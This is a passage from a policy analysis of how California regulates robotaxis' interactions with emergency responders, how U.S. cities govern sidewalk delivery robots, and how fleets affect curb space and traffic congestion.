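| Interaction plan | Instructions for identifying, approaching, immobilizing and removing the car | Crews must learn it beforehand |
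| Emergency phone line | A person who answers within 30 seconds whenever the cars are on the road | A quick answer doesn't guarantee a quick move |
| Two-way voice link in the car | A person who responds within 30 seconds | It needs a working connection |
| Manual override | Access and training for police and firefighters | Some cars have no steering wheel |
| Emergency geofence | An order to the fleet, within two minutes, to leave or avoid an area | Individual cars have no deadline for leaving |

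The person who answers must be able to stop the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. They must also know where the cars are and what they are doing. But the qualifications companies require of remote assistants vary widely, as Markey (2026) complained in a letter to NHTSA.

During the December blackout, before the 30-second limit took effect, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. That wait was avoidable. If each call took 10 minutes, all 31 required just over five hours of work. Four people could have handled them even if they had all come within two hours, although answering each one within 30 seconds would have required a few more people.

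Waymo's cars have a manual override, but cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have no steering wheel, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Under a second law, SB 1246, remote staff must be able to put cars without manual controls in neutral from July 2028, so that responders can push them. Each company writes its own interaction plan, so a firefighter may have to remember several. A standard place for the override and a standard way to shut off the power would be easier to remember, but the companies would have to agree on them or a regulator would have to set them.

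A federal regulator might have to set the rules for how police and firefighters direct driverless cars. Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech warn that even California's requirement for a voice link may intrude on NHTSA's authority over vehicle design.

### Following one geofence message

A geofence is a digital boundary that machines must stay inside or outside. Suppose an apartment building catches fire in a four-block area. A robotaxi from one operator enters the area every 30 seconds and normally takes two minutes to cross it. The times below are invented, except for the two-minute legal limit.

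| Minutes after the first call | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The incident commander asks a dispatcher to keep robotaxis out for 90 minutes |
| 1 | The dispatcher sends the operator the location and duration |
| 3 | The operator orders its fleet to leave or avoid the area, just within the limit |
| 5 | Every car with a clear road has left, but two are stuck behind fire engines |
| 8 | A remote worker gets one of them to back out |
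| 14 | A firefighter uses the manual override to move the other |

Six cars enter during the first three minutes, four of them after the operator has received the order. Software that forwarded the order within five seconds would keep out nearly all of those four. It would do little for the two stuck cars, and the cars with a clear road would have left within two minutes anyway. A geofence therefore helps mainly by keeping more cars from arriving.

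California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the rules, states that cars already inside a zone must exit. The law requires only that the operator order them out within two minutes. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department revised its definition of an "avoidance area" after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. An operator could meet the deadline even if its last car left 11 minutes after the order.

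The weaker wording is reasonable because no company can promise to move a car trapped behind a fire engine. But the state could have required the operator to tell the commander which cars remained and why.

### Where the message can fail

After an official asks to start sending geofence messages, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the information needed to do so. A fire department that doesn't ask until its first big fire may have no agreed way to send the messages.

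Officials can send a message by any commonly available method, and the law sets no procedure for checking that the sender is genuine. The two-minute limit starts when the operator receives the message, which leaves little time to call back. Issuing passwords or agreeing on phone numbers during setup would be sensible. A single system for all operators would be even better, because a dispatcher could then close an area to every fleet with one message.

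The law doesn't require the operator to acknowledge a dispatcher's message until July 2028, when the operator will have two minutes to do so. Until then, a dispatcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the operator is acting on the message or never received it.

A car that has lost its connection won't get the order, so it may drive into the area or stop there. The operator should be able to identify cars that have not confirmed the order, and a list of them would help the commander.

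The law doesn't cover what to do with passengers. A car taking someone home to an address inside the zone can drop them at the edge. But if a passenger is already near a gunman or a wildfire, the car should drive them out rather than make them walk. People waiting inside the zone may lose their ride when they need it most.

A geofence may direct a car to leave an area while an officer beside it wants it to stay put, perhaps because the way out crosses a fire hose. AB 1777 doesn't specify which instruction the car should follow. The officer's instruction should normally take priority, because the officer can see the street. All operators would need to program their cars to follow the same rule, or officers would have to learn how each company's cars respond.

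In August 2025, dispatchers in Phoenix and San Francisco used a less formal system. They entered the type and location of an emergency and emailed the robotaxi companies, which were supposed to keep their cars away. Armand Shahbazian of Seattle's transportation department told Marketplace that what followed was "a little bit of a black box", because cities could not be sure that the companies were able to use the information. California has since improved on this by adding a deadline and the threat of permit restrictions, but the deadline applies to a step that a computer can do in seconds, and the commander still has no assured way to check that the cars are leaving.

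### Have the orders worked?

Neither the DMV nor the operators appear to have published how many geofence orders officials have issued since 1 July 2026, or how many the fleets obeyed.

The DMV's new reports on vehicle immobilizations will help a little, because companies must report whether a stopped car was blocking an emergency vehicle or interfering with an emergency scene. But the reports would not include a car that drives through a crime scene, as one did in Atlanta, because that car isn't immobilized. From July 2028, the DMV must publish quarterly statistics for each company, based on records that include responses to officials' requests. The most useful figures would be how many cars entered a zone after the operator received the message, and how long the last one took to leave.

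In one well-documented failure since July, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in November. The officers were carrying out a traffic break, according to Woodard (2026) in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*. In a traffic break, patrol cars drive ahead of the traffic, often weaving across the lanes, to slow or stop everyone behind them. A geofence would have been of little use because a car at 65 mph travels more than two miles in the two minutes that an operator has to issue the order, and the patrol cars are moving too, so the Waymo had to interpret the maneuver by itself.

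After the state's freeway ban, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). That was prudent because its cars elsewhere run the same software.

### Who pays when responders move the cars?

At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Conklin (2026) made the same complaint for the League of California Cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. He pointed out that state law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene, and argued that taxpayers should not bear the cost.

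The direct cost has probably been small so far. By Conklin's count, first responders moved the car themselves in only two of more than 60 cases during the blackout. Half an hour of one officer's time, as at Redwood City, might cost $50 to $100. The more serious problem is that the officer could have been helping with the fire. Billing the company afterward would not change that, so getting a technician there quickly matters more than reimbursement.

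The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents the companies, opposed SB 1246. It argued that the state should see how the July rules worked before adding more, and that the companies had already worked hard to train responders. The industry could also point out that human drivers create far more work for emergency services. California had 194,547 police-reported crashes in 2023. If robotaxis crash less often, they may save responders more time than they waste.

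That may well be true, but it is a weak reason to have firefighters move stalled cars. Only the operator can decide how many technicians to hire, and it has less reason to hire them if the fire department does the job for free.

The companies had a stronger case against some of the details. One draft required a technician to respond within 10 minutes regardless of geography or traffic, according to Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. Another required one remote worker for every five cars. Waymo had 3,000 cars on the road and about 70 remote workers on duty, and would have needed 600.

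The governor signed a softer version on 30 September 2026. From July 2028, companies must dispatch a technician immediately when a car blocks traffic or an official asks for one, and remote staff must be able to respond immediately to calls. The DMV will set guidelines for technicians' arrival times that account for traffic, location and fleet size. A city or county can seek a penalty if a car obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. This is a reasonable compromise, but 30 minutes is a long time at a fire, and the penalty might not have applied to the Redwood City car.

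### Could someone misuse these powers?

An override that any firefighter can use quickly may also help a thief. Police and firefighters throughout the state need to know how it works, so the method is unlikely to stay secret. A remote worker could check the car's cameras before unlocking the controls, but that fails when the connection is down, which is when responders most need the override. A physical key, like those fire crews carry for elevators, would work without a connection, but someone could copy it. Limiting the car to walking pace in override mode would make it less attractive to steal and still let a firefighter move it out of the way.

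A false geofence message could do more damage than the traffic cones that activists put on robotaxis in 2023. The activists had to stop the cars one at a time, but someone who successfully posed as a dispatcher could send every robotaxi out of a district at once and jam the streets around it.

Genuine officials could misuse the power too. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, demonstrators burned at least six Waymos, and activists claimed that the police received footage from the cars' cameras. Waymo suspended service downtown and did so again during later protests. A geofence could protect the cars, but it would also remove cameras that might record the police and deprive people of rides they might need to get away.

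The law limits geofence messages to sudden, unexpected events that demand immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. That should exclude a peaceful march planned weeks ahead, but officials could interpret "property" broadly. They must base the initial duration on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, but they can extend it. The law sets no maximum duration and doesn't require officials to publish their reasons. A public log of each message, with the agency, area, duration and reason, would make misuse easier to detect and show how often officials use the power.

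## Who decides whether delivery robots may use the sidewalk?

California officials can order robotaxis out of an emergency area for a few hours, but people still disagree about whether delivery robots should be allowed on the sidewalk at all. In the United States, whether they may use it depends on how much of the decision a state leaves to its cities.

Many states classify the robots as personal delivery devices and give them the rights and duties of a pedestrian, which saves lawmakers from writing a separate traffic code. The robots may use sidewalks and crosswalks but must wait at a red hand signal, which the Serve robot in West Hollywood apparently failed to do. Pedestrians have equal standing with one another, so this status doesn't settle who steps aside when a robot meets a person. Florida's law therefore also requires robots to yield to pedestrians and not unreasonably interfere with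 them or with traffic, according to Miami-Dade County's draft *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026), which recites the state law.

Florida and Virginia give cities different powers over delivery robots. Virginia's 2017 law, the first in the country, originally limited robots to 50 pounds without cargo and 10 mph, and let cities set stricter limits or ban them entirely. Florida cities can regulate safety, but they can't ban the robots or decide how many operate, according to the Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables*. States also set different weight and speed limits. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows 550 pounds, eleven times Virginia's original limit, and up to 25 mph on roads.

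Operators have reason to prefer one rule for a whole state. Miami-Dade County alone has 34 municipalities, and a lunch order may cross from one to the next. This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Software can easily switch a robot's speed limit from 8 mph to 7 at a city boundary, but an operator can't easily comply if one city requires a red rear light and its neighbor requires an amber one. A single state rule therefore makes more sense for equipment than for speeds and hours on particular streets, because cities know those streets better than the state does.

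### Chicago's pilot

Chicago requires a permit to run a delivery robot. The city council approved a pilot in September 2022, using a type of permit meant for businesses that fit no existing license. According to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022), these permits last two years, cannot be renewed, and restrict robots to specified zones. The transportation department was to assess whether robots could work "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

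In Chicago, Coco got its license in November 2024 and Serve started in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. By March 2026 they had about 100 robots in the city, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026), an article that is partly machine-written. The Chicago Sun-Times (2026) reports that a human always monitors a Coco robot, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves and people step in when necessary.

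*Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a Chicago Tribune article reprinted by Government Technology, reports that the two companies disclosed only a handful of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk in 2025. If a handful means five, that is about one incident every 6,000 miles. This is fairly reassuring about injuries, but it does little to answer the question the city set out to study. The permit terms require companies to report injuries, so a robot that blocks the sidewalk while someone with a walker waits, and then drives on, would probably not appear in the reports.

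CBS News reports that Anthony Jonas needed stitches after he turned a corner near his apartment, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag. The Tribune describes a man in Lincoln Park who needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot on his way to a bus. This may be the same accident. Serve said the man had walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him.

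In March 2026 a Serve robot drove into the glass side of a bus shelter in West Town. Two days later a Coco robot broke a shelter in Old Town. Coco's head of safety, Carl Hansen, said this was the company's first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries. The city held both companies responsible for the repairs. Neither had explained the cause when the Tribune reported the crashes, though cameras and laser sensors have trouble detecting glass. Because bus shelters don't move, operators could also mark every one on their maps. Nobody disputes that a robot should avoid a bus shelter, so better machines can solve this problem.

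A cluster of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk in September 2026. Coco told ABC7 Chicago that a deployment error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, and that it had cleared them within minutes and fixed the routing (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). Coco owned every machine in the jam, as Waymo did on the dead-end street in San Francisco, and could have released them one at a time.

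### Overturned robots and constant cameras

People have also attacked the robots. Chicago's records mention a Coco robot "recovered" from a canal in July 2025 and three Serve robots flipped that December, one during a delivery. A flipped robot still takes up the sidewalk and can get in the way of people with strollers. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), however, mentions people helping robots stuck in the snow.

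If a vandal tips over a robot, the operator can send someone to pick it up and use its cameras to identify the vandal. Those cameras also film everyone else nearby. Each Coco robot has five, which record constantly. In October 2026, two class-action lawsuits accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy* (2026). Coco's website also describes its growing video collection as material for training its navigation software, which has little to do with identifying vandals. A city could reasonably allow the cameras but limit how long companies keep the footage and what else they use it for.

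### A petition, a ward survey and a deadline

Josh Robertson, a resident of the Lakeview neighborhood, started a petition to pause the pilot after his family, out on a walk, instinctively got out of a robot's way. The petition had over 800 signatures when CBS News reported on it, and later more than 4,000, according to Chicago Gust, a little-known local site. The most common complaint was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Robertson asked the city, which had called the pilot an assessment, to publish its safety and accessibility findings and discuss them at a public hearing.

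The strongest opposition came from the 1st Ward, which includes Wicker Park and Logan Square. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, held a meeting with both companies about expanding there, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*, and surveyed residents. He got roughly 500 responses, and nearly 83% "strongly disagreed" with letting the robots go beyond Wicker Park's eastern border, according to Briefly's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. That is about 415 people in a ward of roughly 55,000, and because respondents chose to take part, the survey can't establish what most residents think. Still, La Spata had little reason to expect support for an expansion. He let Coco keep its small area east of Wood Street and blocked both companies from going further.

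A ward boundary is an arbitrary limit for a delivery area, since people on both sides order from the same restaurants, but it lets one neighborhood refuse the robots while another accepts them. In early December 2026, Serve expanded to the South Side neighborhoods of Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, where more than 48,000 people live, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

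The pilot ends after May 2027 unless the council acts. By then, restaurants and customers in the new areas may depend on the service, which would make it harder to let the pilot lapse. That is a good reason for the city to publish its findings well before the vote.

### What researchers have seen on sidewalks

Field studies suggest that people do much of the yielding. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) draws on observations of robots and interviews with passers-by during a public pilot in Pittsburgh. Robots distracted and obstructed people, including children and people walking dogs, and people freed robots that were stuck. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) analyzed video of robots on ordinary streets and found that the robots got through largely because people nearby accommodated them.

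This matches Robertson's experience, and it weakens a rule that robots must yield. If people on foot always step aside first, a robot can comply with the rule for months without giving way. But a robot that doesn't give way will block someone who can't step aside. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, was crossing a street when a delivery robot stopped on the curb ramp she needed, and she was still in the road when the light changed.

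Cyclists have a different problem because they arrive faster. *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists* (Gehrke et al., 2023) uses video of encounters on a university campus in Arizona to measure post-encroachment time, the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If a robot clears a point at 10 seconds and a bicycle reaches it at 11, the post-encroachment time is 1 second, which is uncomfortably close. The measure works well for near misses, but it would miss what happened to Ackerman, because a person who stops and waits for a robot produces a long gap that looks safe.

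Small studies are also unlikely to include many wheelchair users. If researchers watch 300 encounters and see no one get blocked, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. If one passer-by in a hundred uses a wheelchair, they would have to watch about 30,000 encounters to see 300 that involve a wheelchair user. Complaints and petitions may be a city's best early evidence about such rare encounters, though they are a poor measure of how often problems happen. A city could also recruit wheelchair users and blind people to travel set routes among the robots, which would yield far more relevant encounters per hour.

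### A wheelchair and a robot on a narrow sidewalk

American accessibility standards allow 30 inches for the width of an occupied wheelchair. The table shows how much room a 24-inch-wide robot leaves when it stays in the middle of the sidewalk and when it pulls over to the very edge.

| Clear width of sidewalk | Room on each side of a robot in the middle | Room beside a robot at the edge | Can the wheelchair pass? |
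|---|---|---|---|
| 48 inches | 12 inches | 24 inches | No |
| 60 inches | 18 inches | 36 inches | Only if the robot pulls over |
| 72 inches | 24 inches | 48 inches | Only if the robot pulls over |
| 96 inches | 36 inches | 72 inches | Yes |

On the two middle rows, the outcome depends entirely on where the robot drives. Rhonda Anderson, the vice mayor of Coral Gables, near Miami, complained that Serve's robots "straddle the center" even where the sidewalk is wider. Yariel Diaz, Serve's director of accessibility, replied that the middle is safest because it keeps the robot away from opening car doors and from people who step in from the street. Both are right, and a robot can address both concerns by driving in the middle while the sidewalk is empty and pulling over as soon as it detects someone coming. Another Coral Gables commissioner said that robots had stopped to let him go first, so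 they evidently yield to some people.

When a wheelchair user and a delivery robot meet on the 48-inch sidewalk, one of them has to back up. Suppose the narrow stretch is 120 feet long, and they meet after the wheelchair user has gone 30 feet and the robot 90. The wheelchair user can reverse at 1 mph and the robot at 3 mph, so either would need about 20 seconds to back out. A rule that minimized total delay, like the default in Open-RMF, would not favor either one. If the robot had gone any farther before they met, the rule would make the wheelchair user back up.

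When a delivery robot and a wheelchair user meet on a sidewalk too narrow for them to pass, the robot should always reverse, however far it has come. The wheelchair user may be unable to see a curb or a tree root behind them, while the robot can have rear cameras and has nobody on board to hurt. The robot also should not enter a narrow stretch that already has someone in it. Diaz told the Miami Herald that a robot unable to move quickly will stop and leave the next step to its remote supervisor. On a narrow sidewalk, the robot then blocks the way until the supervisor acts. Anderson said a stopped robot clearly violates the Americans with Disabilities Act if it forces a wheelchair user to back up. She may be too confident about the law, because the act's measurements mostly govern how a city builds its sidewalks, but her practical objection is sound.

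A rule that robots yield to people also doesn't cover what happens when two robots meet. A Coco robot and a Serve robot, each 24 inches wide, would need the full width of a 48-inch sidewalk to pass each other. If each treats the other as a pedestrian, both wait, so the companies need a shared tiebreaker, such as requiring the robot with less distance to back up to give way.

### The operators' case, and the case for a ban

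The operators' best argument is that their robots replace car trips. When Culver City, California, approved a one-year pilot in August 2026, Jonas Pierce of Coco told the council that it makes no sense to move a one-pound burrito less than a mile in a two-ton car, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026). A two-ton car at 25 mph has roughly 450 times the kinetic energy of a 220-pound robot at 5 mph, so someone who cares mainly about deaths and serious injuries should be willing to accept quite a few sidewalk nuisances to get that car off the road.

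The number of car trips the robots replace is much less certain. Some of the meals would otherwise have gone by bicycle, and some customers would have walked. Even if every robot mile in Chicago in 2025 had replaced a car mile, the robots would have replaced only 30,000 miles of driving, about what two or three American cars drive in a year. The argument therefore depends mostly on what much larger fleets would do, and larger fleets would also block more sidewalks. The companies could strengthen their case by publishing how restaurants in the same area made deliveries before and after the robots came.

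The robots can also help people with disabilities. Coco shares its map of obstacles with a navigation app for blind people, and its data helped get ramps built in Venice Beach. The shared map would be more useful if it included the current position of every robot, since a parked robot is an obstacle too.

Campaigners for a ban base their case on the sidewalk being the only part of the street free of vehicles. In October 2026 the British walking charity Living Streets called for a UK-wide ban on delivery robots on pavements, citing a YouGov poll, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham were joining trials of the robots at the time. Toronto banned them from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021.

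A ban on sidewalk robots has practical advantages that its opponents tend to underrate. A police officer can enforce it at a glance, without checking how long a robot stood still or whether it yielded. It protects people who would stop going out alone rather than file a complaint. It is also easier to impose early, when a city has to refuse a hundred robots rather than remove ten thousand. The main weakness of a nationwide ban is that sidewalks vary. On a wide suburban path with few walkers, robots may do almost no harm, and a ban would give up whatever reduction in car trips they offer. Banning them only from sidewalks below a certain width would deal with the worst conflicts and leave wider sidewalks open to them.

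Cities often want the revenue and data that Next City describes. But a city that takes a share of the revenue gains from every additional robot, even on sidewalks that are already too crowded. A fee that rises with crowding would reduce this problem, much as curb prices can for cars.

### Miami-Dade's attempt to write the rules

Miami Beach was the first city in Florida to regulate delivery robots. Miami Today's *Miami Beach puts delivery robots on shorter leash* (2026) reports that a commissioner, Ms. Bhatt, planned to return with photographs of standoffs, tipped-over machines and collisions. Coral Gables followed with a 7 mph limit, below the 8 mph Serve prefers, and gave the company six months to comply. In Chicago, Serve and Coco both say their robots can't exceed 5 mph. If so, Serve can set the speed city by city, and a lower limit would slow its deliveries somewhat but require no new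 hardware.

Miami-Dade County then drafted countywide rules, which each municipality could replace with its own. The proposal changed considerably between July and November 2026. The later figures come from Hits 97.3's *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (2026).

| | July draft | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on sidewalks | 10 mph | 8 mph |
| Speed in crowded areas | 6 mph | 6 mph |
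| Speed in crosswalks | 5 mph | 10 mph |
| Longest stop when not delivering | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Fine | $250, then $500 | $250 to $500 |

Doubling the speed in crosswalks reduces the time a robot spends in front of cars. It needs about 5.5 seconds to cross a 40-foot road at 5 mph and 2.7 seconds at 10 mph. But a faster robot also gives a turning driver less time to notice it and would hit a person harder. The longer stopping limit is more clearly a concession to the operators. The July draft separately banned stopping anywhere that obstructs pedestrians, which matters more than either time limit.

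The July draft also shows how hard it is to write rules for a robot that loses contact with its operator. It required the robot to stop automatically, but not in a prohibited place such as a crosswalk. A robot that lost its signal halfway across a road would therefore have to finish crossing by itself and continue past the textured warning pad on the far side, where stopping was also prohibited. That is easier for a robot that normally drives itself than for one that depends on a remote driver. The requirement is still sensible, and it is stricter than the rules under which robotaxis stood in traffic when their connections failed.

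Other parts of the draft were weaker. It required operators to report injuries and property damage within 24 hours, but not blocked sidewalks, the most common complaint in Chicago. It gave them six hours to remove a broken robot after learning of it, which is a long time for a wheelchair user who can't get past. It also required robots to make a sound that could alert people within 15 feet, but a robot at 8 mph and a blind person walking toward it at 3 mph would cover that distance in less than a second.

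The fines would have had little effect without inspections. If an inspector catches one blocked sidewalk in a thousand, a $500 fine averages 50 cents per violation. The draft did require every robot to display an identification number and a code linking to the operator's contact details, so a passer-by could at least report the right machine.

The draft also let the county cap the number of robots under each permit, as long as the cap didn't effectively prohibit them in any area. An operator might well have challenged this provision, since Florida cities can't decide how many robots operate, according to the Miami Herald.

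In the end, the obstacle to the plan was that it would cost more than its fees would raise, which the county's code forbids, according to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026). The shortfall is unsurprising because the July draft charged for applications, and a single permit could cover a whole fleet. If the county needed $200,000 a year for staff, four operators would each have to pay $50,000, which could keep out a small newcomer. If the county charged per robot instead, the fee would be $400 each for 500 robots, and revenue would rise with the county's workload.

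### Permits that a robot's software can read

A digital permit would make local rules easier to follow and check. The city would publish a file, instead of a paper document, that specifies which robots may operate, where, at what hours and speeds, and until what date. The Mobility Data Specification, a data format that cities first used for shared scooters, now also covers delivery robots.

Suppose a robot gets an order at 1:50 pm, and its shortest route passes through a school zone that closes to robots at 2:00. Before it leaves, its software compares the zone's hours with the planned arrival time and picks a longer route. The permit must also specify, as VDA 5050 does for warehouse zones, what the robot does if it is running late and the zone closes while it is inside. Near a school, leaving is clearly best. The city can then compare the robot's location records with the permit, but those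 records come from the operator, so the city would still need to check occasionally on the street.

Digital permits work well for specifying where and when robots may operate, but less well for specifying how they should behave around people. A file can contain "6 mph on this block", but "yield to pedestrians" leaves each company to decide how early to pull over and how much room to leave. ISO 4448, a series of international documents on robots in public areas, is meant to provide common terms and expected behavior for sidewalks and curbs. Its published overview is a technical report, a type of ISO document that contains no requirements, so a city would have to write the parts it wants into its permits. Common sounds, such as one signal for "a robot is waiting for you to pass", may be the most valuable part for blind people.

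### Delivery vehicles on the road

Chinese companies such as Neolix and Zelos avoid most of these sidewalk conflicts by using the road. Their driverless delivery vehicles, which look like small vans without a cab, carry parcels between depots and neighborhood collection points. Each vehicle can carry far more than a sidewalk robot, and it doesn't take sidewalk space from wheelchair users. Thousands are in service, and city authorities decide which roads they may use.

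The vans have to deal with cars and cyclists instead, at speeds where a mistake can kill someone. They also stop at the roadside, so somebody has to carry the parcel to the door or come out to collect it. This suits a batch of parcels better than a single hot meal. American cities could push more deliveries onto the road, especially in states like Pennsylvania whose laws already allow it, but a robot limited to 5 mph would be a hazard in most traffic lanes. A faster vehicle would have to compete with delivery trucks, buses and robotaxis for space to stop at the curb.

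## How can fleets share curbs, road capacity and charging points?

A robotaxi that waits at the curb takes a space that a delivery truck or a bus might need, and one that drives around instead slows the traffic behind it. The operator bears only part of the harm in either case, so it can make choices that are sensible for itself but leave the street worse for everyone, including its own passengers. The economist Arthur Pigou described this problem in 1920 with an example of two roads.

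### Pigou's two roads

Suppose drivers can choose between two roads to the same place. One always takes an hour. The other takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the traffic uses it, so it takes 30 minutes with half the traffic and an hour with all of it. Drivers who care only about their own trip all choose the second road, because it is never slower than the first, and their trips all take an hour. If half the drivers used each road, half would take 60 minutes and half 30, for an average of 45. Nobody would be worse off, but the split wouldn't last, because any driver on the first road could save nearly half an hour by switching.

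An operator has some reason to limit its use of the second road, because each car it adds there delays its other cars on that road. Suppose *n* equal fleets make up all the traffic, and each minimizes its own total travel time. If a fleet's cars on the second road make up a share *y* of all traffic, moving one more car there adds *x* hours for that car's trip and *y* hours of delay for the fleet's other cars, but saves an hour on the first road. The fleet stops moving cars across when *x* + *y* = 1. The fleets are identical, so *y* = *x*/*n*, which gives *x* = *n*/(*n* + 1).

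| Equal fleets | Share on the second road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 minutes (0.75 hours) |
| 2 | 67% | 46.7 minutes (0.78 hours) |
| 4 | 80% | 50.4 minutes (0.84 hours) |
| 10 | 91% | 55.0 minutes (0.92 hours) |
| Every driver for themselves | 100% | 60.0 minutes (1 hour) |

A single fleet is best for traffic, but it rules out competition. A second fleet adds only 100 seconds to the average trip, and a monopolist's fares could easily hurt passengers more than that delay. Competing operators could instead agree to put fewer cars on the street, though such an agreement would closely resemble a cartel.

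A toll can produce the 45-minute average without a merger or an agreement. For individual drivers, the toll must equal the value of 30 minutes of their time, which is the total delay that one more car causes the others at the best split. For two equal fleets, a toll worth 15 minutes is enough, because half of that delay already falls on the operator's own cars. An individual driver on the second road then spends 30 minutes driving and pays the equivalent of another 30, so the gain goes to whoever collects the toll, and drivers benefit only if the city returns the revenue or spends it well.

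Most drivers on real streets are still human. If one fleet has 2% of the cars and everyone else chooses their own route, the fleet will move half its cars to the slow road, and the average trip will fall from 60 minutes to 59.4. The human drivers give up nothing and do slightly better than the fleet, so an operator that small has little reason to restrain itself. Pigou's example also assumes that every car's delay matters to somebody, but an empty robotaxi has no passenger to delay.

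### Nearly half the miles carry nobody

California requires robotaxi operators to divide their miles into three periods: waiting or repositioning without a request, driving to a pick-up, and carrying a passenger. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim) finds that Waymo had a passenger on board for about 54% of the 86.3 million miles it drove in the state from August 2023 to December 2025. The share was 36% in the first month and leveled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8 over the whole period, but more than 40% of the driving was still empty, a share similar to estimates for Uber and Lyft.

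The trend reversed in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard reports that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the second quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, and that the share of miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. By these figures, about 85% of the additional miles were empty, and empty miles per ride rose from roughly 2.8 to 3.9. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new service areas, or that they were badly spread out after a pause in freeway service. The last two causes would be temporary, but if the first is the main one, the problem could persist for as long as Waymo keeps adding cars faster than demand grows.

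In Emily Smith's *Why, Robot* (2026), the transport writer David Zipper said industry insiders had assured him that empty driving would fall to very low levels. Abdelhalim found the empty driving less surprising, because robotaxis have to spread out from depots while human drivers start work from homes all over a city. He also found that a larger fleet offsets some of its own efficiency gains.

Competition adds to the empty miles. If idle cars are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one falls with the square root of their number. If two companies each have half the cars, a passenger who uses only one company's app will on average be 1.4 times as far from the nearest car they can book as they would be if one company had them all. With four equal companies, they will be twice as far. An app that offered every company's cars would remove much of this extra distance and still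 let the companies compete on price.

Nobody has measured how much robotaxis slow a city's traffic as a whole. A meta-analysis of 26 articles found that widespread use of automated vehicles would increase driving by an average of 5.95%. Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, stresses that this figure is an average of researchers' estimates, not a measured effect of today's robotaxis. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Study* (2026) adds that driving increases even if people share the vehicles. Waymo's 33.3 million miles in the third quarter were about 0.04% of all driving in California, far too few to affect traffic statewide. But those miles are concentrated in a few crowded districts, so researchers should measure the effect there.

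### Should an empty robotaxi park or keep moving?

Waymo would like its cars to wait at the curb between rides, which the industry calls staging. In *Waymo Speaks*, Fleisher (2026), the company's policy research manager, argues that cities should create permits for staging because a fleet operator pays for every empty mile and so shares the city's interest in avoiding them. Waymo already prefers off-street lots and limits itself to one waiting car on each side of a block.

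The main evidence in Hubbard's *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (2026) is a simulation of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, told Hubbard that banning the cars from waiting at the curb increased total driving by 60%, to about 565,000 kilometers a day. That is roughly 3 extra kilometers per trip. Waymo proposed the study and helped design the experiments, but Hyland said the researchers made the final choices and used no Waymo data.

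The direction of the result is hardly in doubt, but its size depends on what a banned car does instead. In this simulation, the software sent idle cars on short "fake" trips around the places where it expected demand. A ban on selected streets also had a much smaller effect. In *Op-Ed* (Kucera, 2026), a San Francisco transportation advocate objects that the city hasn't banned staging, since a robotaxi may already use a legal space if it follows the parking rules and pays. He asks whether Waymo wants the space for free and whether anyone else could use it. These are good questions that Fleisher's article doesn't answer.

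Charging for curb parking can backfire if driving is cheaper. *Study* (Plautz, 2019) describes an early game-theory analysis that found driverless cars would circle rather than pay to park. Suppose a meter costs $4 an hour and an empty car costs 30 cents a mile to run. At 15 mph, circling costs $4.50 an hour, so the car parks. At 5 mph, it costs $1.50, so the car crawls around the block, which is especially bad for traffic. Fleisher is right that Waymo pays for its empty miles, but the crawling car also delays the people behind it.

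A fee of 40 cents per empty mile would raise the cost of crawling to only $3.50 an hour, still less than metered parking. A fee of 5 cents per empty minute would raise it to $4.50. Charging by the minute works better here because a slow car takes up the road for longer.

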